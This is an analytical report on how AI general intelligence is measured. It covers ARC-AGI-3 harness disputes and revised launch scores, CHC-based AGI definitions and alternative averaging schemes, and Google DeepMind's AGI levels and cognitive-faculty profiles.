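The Foundation had some evidence for this policy. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. The Foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen did not carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games, so the example shows only that the harness helped much more in some games than in others.

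Later evidence suggests that some harnesses do carry over to other benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness.

OpenAI's objection was about memory, not game strategy. It uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and trains its models to work with them. A test without them shows how the model performs in conditions few customers would choose. According to The Decoder, the Foundation replied that using a single approach, without company-specific settings, keeps the comparison fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether the Foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for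 Claude, which would have made the conditions less equal than they looked.

The Foundation's own paper offers a way to separate the two kinds of help. In it, the Foundation predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning had. By that standard, a memory setting that serves every customer, whatever the task, is part of the product, while a list of tips for solving grid games is preparation for this particular test.

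With GPT-6 Astra, the Foundation began reporting scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compressing long conversations. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two harnesses measure different things.

The Standard score measures how well a model learns when it has to decide what to write down. This skill matters because any long project will eventually exceed a model's memory. But a model that has always been able to rely on its earlier reasoning may write poor notes for lack of practice. The Provider Adapter score measures how well the model learns with the memory its developer designed for it. It is more comparable to the human baseline, because the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move.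 But outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning to check what the model remembered.

The Standard scores are better for comparing two companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter scores are better for choosing a system to buy.

### Astra's scores at different effort levels

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels in both harnesses. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

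| Effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to its score and nearly halved the cost. Astra reasoned more but needed fewer moves, so it made fewer paid requests.

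With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting had little effect on Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the high score presumably depended on the adapter's other functions, such as keeping and compressing the game history. Retained reasoning may therefore explain less of Astra's gain than OpenAI's account of Sol suggests.

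TNW's title overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two kinds of memory, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness could not have produced 99.9% without a better model. Astra also did much better than Sol in the plainer setup, scoring 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. However, TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which its own launch coverage also made, was misleading because it changed both the model and the harness.

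### What OpenAI revised

The draft of OpenAI's launch post sent to the press gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%. OpenAI's published text gives 99.9%, though TNW saw 99.99%. The 98.6% and 99.9% scores match the Foundation's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one run with another. The Provider Adapter scores don't rise steadily with effort, which suggests that differences of a point or so are mostly chance. The 99.9% score therefore probably came from the luckiest of several nearly perfect runs.

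OpenAI made other changes after publication. TNW relays an investigation by Emily Forlini of Fortune, who compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics:

- Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.
- The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%.
- Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%.
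- Two Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, went up.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That may account for some of the changes, but a drop of almost ten points is larger than that. The new ExploitBench figure also differs because it reflects an effort level that customers can't buy for Sol. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data, considers late changes routine and suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score. An explanation would have let readers distinguish a correction from the choice of a more flattering run.

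### What others need to repeat a score

A usable statement of Astra's best result would be that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 semi-private games in one run, at high effort with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817. Without the effort level, someone repeating a Standard run could get a score 24 points different. The number of attempts has to include discarded ones, as Schema's fallback rule shows.

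A score needs to be reported with the set of games it came from, because scores on one set cannot be reliably converted into scores on the other. In April the Foundation described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's two official scores fit the April description, though which set is harder may depend on the model.

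Costs also need to be compared in the same unit. NVIDIA reported 85.1% for an earlier system, NOOA, at under $20 a game. Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, or $18,817 in total. Comparing that total with NOOA's cost per game would greatly exaggerate the difference.

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes the harness code, the settings for each model and replays of the games, which is more than most testers release. It also provides instructions for running the harness and obtaining an official scorecard.

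The main thing missing is repetition, because the Foundation runs each test only once. If we treat the 55 games as a sample of all those the designers might have made, the standard error of a 62.7% score could be as large as 6.5 points. Running the same games again would instead show how much Astra's play varies by chance. Five runs at maximum effort in the Standard harness would have cost about $130,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit. The policy limits a single run to $10,000, and every Astra run in the table exceeded that.

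### Secret games and open checking

Anyone can check a result on the public games if the harness is public too. The Strands Agents team, which makes a software kit for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% and has put code for its harness on GitHub. Secret games guard better against contamination, but outsiders can't run the test on them.

The Foundation limits leaks when it tests commercial models by requiring developers to agree not to retain the test data. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the model came with a requirement that Anthropic retain the data. The Foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

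ARC Prize's list now has scores for Fable 5 on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but not on the third. Opus 5, which Anthropic launched in July without data retention, got an ARC-AGI-3 score immediately. The first Fable model to get one was Fable 5.2, in November. Until then, people had to judge how well Fable models learned new games from the public games, where scores ranged from about 20% in the official harness to 99.2% in Schema.

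As a partial solution for harnesses built by outsiders, the Foundation lets their makers submit open-source code, which it may choose to run on the semi-private games that the makers never see. It accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. Running Schema this way would be a good test of whether its 99.2% depends on the public games.

Readers still have to trust the Foundation about the games themselves. Its donors include AI companies, although its policy denies them influence or special access. Three academics review its methods, but not each result. The Foundation could reduce the need for trust by publishing the semi-private games once a newer version has replaced them. Other researchers could then repeat the old tests, if the companies still offered the same models.

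## Scoring AI on the abilities in human intelligence tests

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns unfamiliar games. Human intelligence tests cover a much wider range of abilities, including vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and speed. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how scores on these tests relate to one another. The leading summary of their findings is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into a set of tests for AI, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

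### How correlations become abilities

Suppose 1,000 people take six tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, number series, pattern puzzles, recall of a word list and recall of a story. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but some pairs of tests are more strongly correlated. Say vocabulary correlates at 0.7 with general knowledge and at 0.42 with each of the other four tests, and the two reasoning tests and the two memory tests form similar pairs.

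Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that would produce these numbers. Three related abilities fit exactly if each correlates at 0.42/0.7 = 0.6 with the other two. A single ability can't explain why the tests form pairs, and if the three abilities were unrelated, tests from different pairs wouldn't correlate. A general factor would in turn explain the correlations of 0.6 between abilities if it correlated at √0.6, or about 0.77, with each of them.

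Real data are messier, but CHC theory has the same three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving new kinds of problems). The top level is the general factor, g. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that some broad abilities are closer to g than others. Fluid reasoning usually correlates strongly with g, and processing speed correlates less strongly.

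Because the hierarchy comes from correlations, it describes how people differ. If everyone had an equally good memory, the tests would show no memory factor, even though everyone would still use their memory.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted ten domains from the broad abilities in CHC theory, which coauthor Kevin McGrew helped develop. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

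| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, writing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
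| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Induction is worth four of the reasoning points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece in a grid of shapes. The AI gets the puzzles both as pictures and as descriptions in words. In each form, it earns one point if it beats at least half of people and two points if it reaches the top 10%. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

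Another reasoning point is for adaptation, measured with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. An AI earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total, but GPT-5 did not earn it.

In a test of memory storage, the AI sees a list of 10 to 20 words. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", it has to name them in a new session, without internet search. It passes if it names at least 90% of the words and at least 90% of its answers are on the list.

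Most of the scoring works in steps like these, so a model can improve a lot without gaining a point. For example, a model earns four points for avoiding hallucinations only if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so a model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would still get none of these points.

Full marks require more than the definition suggests. By design, about nine in ten people would fall short of full marks for induction. The tests also include multivariable calculus and making a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than just someone with a degree. They give no score for a person who took all the tests, so we can't tell whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%.

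### Memory storage since 2025

GPT-5 scored lowest on long-term memory storage, where it got zero. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it holds what it reads in a conversation only in its context window (the text it can take into account at once). That information is lost when a new session starts unless other software saves it.

These scores date from October 2025 and may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would score higher with agent software around it, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. In September, a commentary in 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) observed that Astra invents useful notations during a task but does not carry them over to the next one. The commentary reported no memory test, so it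 is only weak evidence that the memory gap remains.

The software around the models has clearly changed. Preserved reasoning, summaries and saved notes helped Astra within an ARC-AGI-3 game, but the storage tests require recall in a new session after a lot of unrelated material.

Whether saved notes should count is debatable. The rules forbid external tools, such as internet search, but don't mention a model's own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as very long context windows "capability contortions", because one strength hides the lack of another. They suggest real storage might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

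If a user wants an assistant to remember how they sign their emails, it makes little difference whether the preference is in the model's weights or in a file. A file would help less with recognizing a voice or redrawing a diagram. About six of the ten storage points are for things a model could write down in words, such as a user's preferences, a procedure or a story, so a grader who allowed notes might give the same system about six more points than one who didn't.

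### How an average hides a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks in nine domains and a zero for memory storage would score 90% despite having what they describe as a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

A geometric mean gives the opposite result. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. With GPT-5's domain scores as percentages, this is

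(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0.

GPT-4 also gets zero, so this measure can't show that GPT-5 improved in seven domains.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise using a family of averages called generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

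| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to geometric (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 58% instead of 57% because of an inconsistency in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper's summary table gives GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the detailed scores are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to four. The abstract uses the summary table's total of 58%, while the discussion and the project page give 57%, which matches the detailed scores.

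GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scored zero in one domain, but it comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, so the domain with a zero score divides the result by only about four. Using a billionth instead would have given 8%. The coherence score depends much less on this choice and would be about 22% with a true zero.

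A more serious problem is that a model can have some of an ability and still score zero in the table. A model that remembered 17 words out of 20 would fail the word-list test, because 85% is below the pass mark. Failing lowers the arithmetic mean by one point but can change the coherence score far more. Fourati imagines a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. The coherence score therefore depends heavily on a score that the original tests recorded only roughly.

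People with very uneven abilities also raise doubts about strict averages. A deaf person might get zero for auditory processing, and so a geometric mean of zero, without being less intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his IQ afterwards was 112, above the average of 100. Like GPT-5, he could use what he had learned earlier. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which supports Fourati's view that a severe weakness in one ability can limit what someone can do with the others.

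Fourati also argues that the coherence scores match results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is fairly close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult language tasks. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance. By the end of 2025, a system using GPT-5.2 had scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the coherence score would have had to triple within months to stay close to the ARC-AGI-2 result.

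The method is more convincing when no score is zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). Its geometric mean is lower mainly because it scored 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%. This weakness would matter to a buyer who needs an assistant to operate a computer, but it is hard to see from the arithmetic mean.

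### Weighting central abilities and testing whether they last

Reynolds objects to weighting the abilities equally and to testing each one only once. Reynolds suggests instead that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of biology for a group of properties that usually occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features because they share ancestors and breed with one another. On this view, general intelligence is made up of abilities and the mechanisms that maintain them, so a test should give more weight to central abilities and check whether they last.

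Each ability's weight is based on how strongly it correlates with g in people and on a judgement about whether the other abilities depend on it. The correlation determines 60% to 90% of the weight. Reynolds gives example weights of 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

These sample weights conflict with the paper's argument. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, but the weights reduce memory storage's share of the total score from 10% to 7%. They would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, because the model is strong in the subjects that count for more.

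The test of lasting memory is more promising. An evaluator teaches the system something and tests it immediately, then again in new sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools. Each later score is divided by the first, and the result is capped at 1. If a system scored 0.8 at first and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the results would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and its retention would be 0.5. Two other measures show whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds when conditions change, and whether it makes fewer errors when it gets feedback.

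Reynolds excludes items from the memory test if their "baseline accuracy" is below 0.1 or above 0.95, but doesn't make clear whether the baseline is measured before or after the teaching. This needs clarifying before anyone could run the test, which requires both completely new facts and items the system learned perfectly. The rule would exclude the new facts if the baseline is measured before the teaching, and the perfectly learned items if it is measured after.

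Reynolds also expects a system with poor retention to get worse at new reasoning problems after three days. This seems unlikely for a model with fixed weights, because every new session starts from the same state. A delay should affect its recall of what someone taught it in an earlier session, but not its general ability to reason.

Another proposal is to remove a system's supporting software step by step. If performance falls gradually, the software was extending a real ability, but if it falls by more than 30 points in one step, Reynolds suspects that the software was replacing a missing one. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score was 37 points lower in the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, which would exceed that limit. But the adapter mainly let Astra keep its own reasoning and history, so the lower score could come from forgetting plans rather than being unable to make them.

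Reynolds hasn't tested any system this way, and the scores in the paper are only illustrations. But Reynolds does make predictions that others could check, such as that if two systems have similar totals but differ in stability, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months.

### Whether equal scores mean equal abilities

For these tests, measurement invariance means that a person and an AI with the same level of an ability have the same expected score on any test of it. If they don't, equal scores may reflect different abilities.

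Psychologists can check this for two groups of people by giving both the same tests. They look at whether the scores correlate in the same pattern in both groups, and whether any test is unexpectedly hard for one group given its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models, which is far too few to estimate correlations. The same check for AI requires factor analysis of many models' scores.

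The two profiles look unlike those of people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. In people, these abilities depend on each other, since a person could hardly learn calculus if they couldn't remember one lesson until the next. GPT-5 learned its mathematics during training, which the storage tests don't measure.

Working memory is another example. One task is to repeat a short series such as "Dog, 7, Apple, 3, Chair". A person has to keep the items in mind, whereas a language model can copy them from its context window. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text but zero for reasoning. In people, working memory and reasoning tend to go together, which is one reason psychologists care about how many items someone can repeat.

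Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that reasoning puzzles such as Raven's matrices predict people's results on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they don't treat the matrices as a measure of a model's overall intelligence. They give every domain the same weight because they don't know which matter most for AI. They say that image generation is only an approximate counterpart to human imagination.

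This defence works well for individual tasks. A model that can name 18 of 20 words two days later can remember word lists, however it does so. The defence works less well for the total score, because equal weighting depends on how the abilities are divided into domains. Reynolds says that CHC theory combines storage and retrieval into one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. Combining them would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Google DeepMind also uses ten faculties but divides them differently.

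The two alternatives rely more heavily on the pattern of human abilities. Fourati cites how these abilities support one another as a reason to penalize uneven profiles, and Reynolds takes most of the weighting from human data. However, Reynolds also proposes an experiment that could replace those data, in which researchers weaken one ability in a model and measure the effect on the rest. Doing the same to a person, such as by disabling their memory, would be unethical.

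### Whether another team could get 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a list of tasks that anyone can try, not a fixed set of questions. This format means that developers can't simply train on the answers, and evaluators can replace a test when a better one comes along. But it also means that the 57% total is the team's own judgement, and they accept that other people may arrive at different totals.

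By a rough count, a little under half of the 100 points have a numerical pass mark on a named test, such as 95% on the maths problems in GSM8K. Another team could run these public tests and compare results, although the paper often treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient. Most of the other points have examples but no precise threshold. A grader must judge whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, or whether a list of uses for a pencil is as good as a typical adult's. The paper also doesn't specify how much text, sound or video makes up "48 hours' worth of experiences" for an AI.

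The two sets of Raven's matrices are private, which protects them from contamination but means outsiders can't check those four points. The paper doesn't identify who graded the answers, publish GPT-5's responses or report how often graders agreed. GPT-5 also ran in "Auto" mode, in which the system chooses how long to reason, so a second attempt might get a different amount of reasoning.

Another team could probably confirm that GPT-5 was strong in mathematics and weak in long-term memory, since those scores were at opposite ends of the scale, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce the exact total. Publishing GPT-5's answers and having a second person grade them would show how much of the total depends on the grader.

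## Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues measured AI against a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind instead compares AI with the whole range of human performance. In 2023 its researchers published a grid of AGI levels, and in 2026 they published a plan for testing ten mental abilities. Shane Legg, who had earlier helped define universal intelligence, worked on both.

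### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

- concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is beside the point
- cover both breadth and level of skill
- require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones
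- require the ability to do a task, not actual use in the economy
- rest on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score automatically
- mark stages along the way instead of a single finishing line

The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
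| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small online jobs for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
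| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than the world's top scientists and does nothing else, so it is rated Superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT could attempt almost any text task. In 2023 it was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, which made ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI".

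The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's written English with that of literate, fluent adults. This makes "Competent" a higher standard than it sounds, because no single person could meet it across most mental tasks. If the tasks included reading X-rays and translating Finnish, a Competent AGI would have to match both a typical radiologist and a typical translator.

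Morris and colleagues did not always follow this rule themselves. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but that is much easier than outperforming 90% of people who draw well.

"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. A very capable system can therefore have little autonomy if its owners prefer to limit it.

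### Why the levels came without a test

The grid does not specify which tasks count, how many of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory, and a system's rating can depend on these choices. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten and at the 30th on the other four. It is an Expert AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means at least 90%.

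Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps in their abilities too. They did not propose a benchmark because the work was complex and needed people from other organizations and disciplines. They said a benchmark should be a "living" collection to which testers keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that people would have to judge. Testers could show that a system had not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

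Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also used levels but graded generality as well. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the grid treats generality as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied these are. A finer scale would help to describe systems that do thirty or three hundred kinds of work, but applying it requires a list of tasks, which neither it nor the original grid provides.

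### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) offered a way to fill the gap by dividing general intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties", so that testers could look for tasks in each one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Faculty | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the surroundings | Counting the cups in a photo |
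| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Moving a mouse to the right button |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one voice in a noisy room |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction | Picking up a card game by watching |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
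| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by logic | Concluding that a shop that never opens on Sundays is shut today |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Realizing that an answer is only a guess |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach | Replanning a trip after a train is cancelled |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in a particular field | Working out why a bicycle's brakes squeak |
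| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding well | Noticing that a polite "maybe" means no |

Problem solving and social cognition are "composite" faculties, which draw on several of the other eight at once.

CHC theory groups abilities by how people's test scores correlate. Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. For example, they list learning a skill by practice as a separate kind of learning, and note that in people it can work independently of learning facts. Such evidence can show that two abilities are distinct in the human brain, but not that they are distinct in a language model.

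Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and accept that some human processes may not matter for AI. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), by other researchers, instead divides abilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills.

Speed is not one of the ten faculties, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a tenth of their total score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, because the profile covers only what a system can do.

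### From tasks to a profile

The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Every task should target a specific ability and stay secret, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, takes its baseline for each level only from the people who completed that level.

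Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. They can average the task scores or use item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each question is.

Here is an invented profile of a system compared with 400 people:

| Faculty | People outperformed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 380 | 95% |
| Reasoning | 372 | 93% |
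| Generation | 360 | 90% |
| Memory | 336 | 84% |
| Attention | 284 | 71% |
| Social cognition | 280 | 70% |
| Perception | 248 | 62% |
| Executive functions | 208 | 52% |
| Metacognition | 96 | 24% |
| Learning | 72 | 18% |

Burnell and colleagues would say that this system has significant weaknesses because it falls below the median in at least one faculty, even though its 66% average sounds better than a typical person. In an office, it might write an excellent report but fail to learn the new filing rules and not notice its mistakes.

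The result for executive functions is too close to call. With 400 people, the standard error of a 52% share is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 47% to 57%. This range accounts only for which people were sampled. The choice of tasks and the system's variation from run to run add uncertainty, and Burnell and colleagues want testers to report all of it.

### Looking for a real profile

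Burnell and colleagues' profiles were also of hypothetical systems. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real model since, so the framework is still only a plan for measurement.

One obstacle is a shortage of tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have trained on them. To help fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited the public to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April and offered $200,000 in prizes.

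The results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. Commenters on Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. nocode.tech concludes that AI evaluation is "broken", but the complaint is about how the entry was written. A test written by AI could still be valid, and checking its questions and results would show whether it is.

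Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions, and one of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In Turn Bench's farm games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources and building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to change plans. Claude Haiku, a small model, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and continued even after calling this a critical mistake.

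In the battle games, creatures have hidden strengths and weaknesses. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept rechecking the bad ones until about turn 13. Then the strengths reversed, so it needed to explore, but it stopped exploring.

All five people who tried the games found them easy. That suggests a real difference between people and these models, but five testers are far too few to estimate a percentile. The designer also acknowledges there is no evidence that Turn Bench scores carry over to practical work.

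*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, in which models drew up staff rotas. Each model was scored from 0 to 100 by comparing its rotas with the best possible ones, which optimization software found. The average score fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on the largest, which had up to 3,360 slots. The ranking also depended on rota size, since GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on medium rotas (85.4 to 53.6) but lost on large ones (31.2 to 47.6). The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 53.8 on large rotas. That might be better than almost anyone could manage by hand, but the score can't be used in a cognitive profile because the published results include no human scores.

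AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, reports that Kang of Kaggle described open-source results as part of the contest's intended outcome. That aim conflicts with the protocol because tests that anyone can download are no longer secret. Google DeepMind could keep the winning designs and write new questions for them. This would be easy for the rotas, which a program generates.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of reliability. It has 544 simple questions in groups of four variants, and 432 of the questions are secret. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.6% when a group counted only if a model solved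 all four variants consistently.

The exam keeps its questions secret, as the protocol requires. But it tests its own set of 20 capabilities and reports the share of questions or groups that a model passes, so it does not produce a profile of the ten faculties either.

Even a complete profile would need further evidence to support it. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex interactions with people. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and that a profile does not replace testing a system on the work it will do.

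### Whether the faculties can be separated

Real tasks rarely use only one faculty. A model that draws up a bad rota may have planned badly, lost track of a rule or made an arithmetic mistake. The definitions of the faculties also overlap. Burnell and colleagues class ignoring irrelevant information as attention, but note that many researchers consider it an executive function. Moving the tasks that test it to executive functions could push the invented system's 52% in that category to either side of the median.

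Burnell and colleagues agree that the faculties interact, which is why they added composite faculties. Their remedy is to use many tasks in different formats, so that the score doesn't depend too heavily on the other abilities any single task happens to require.

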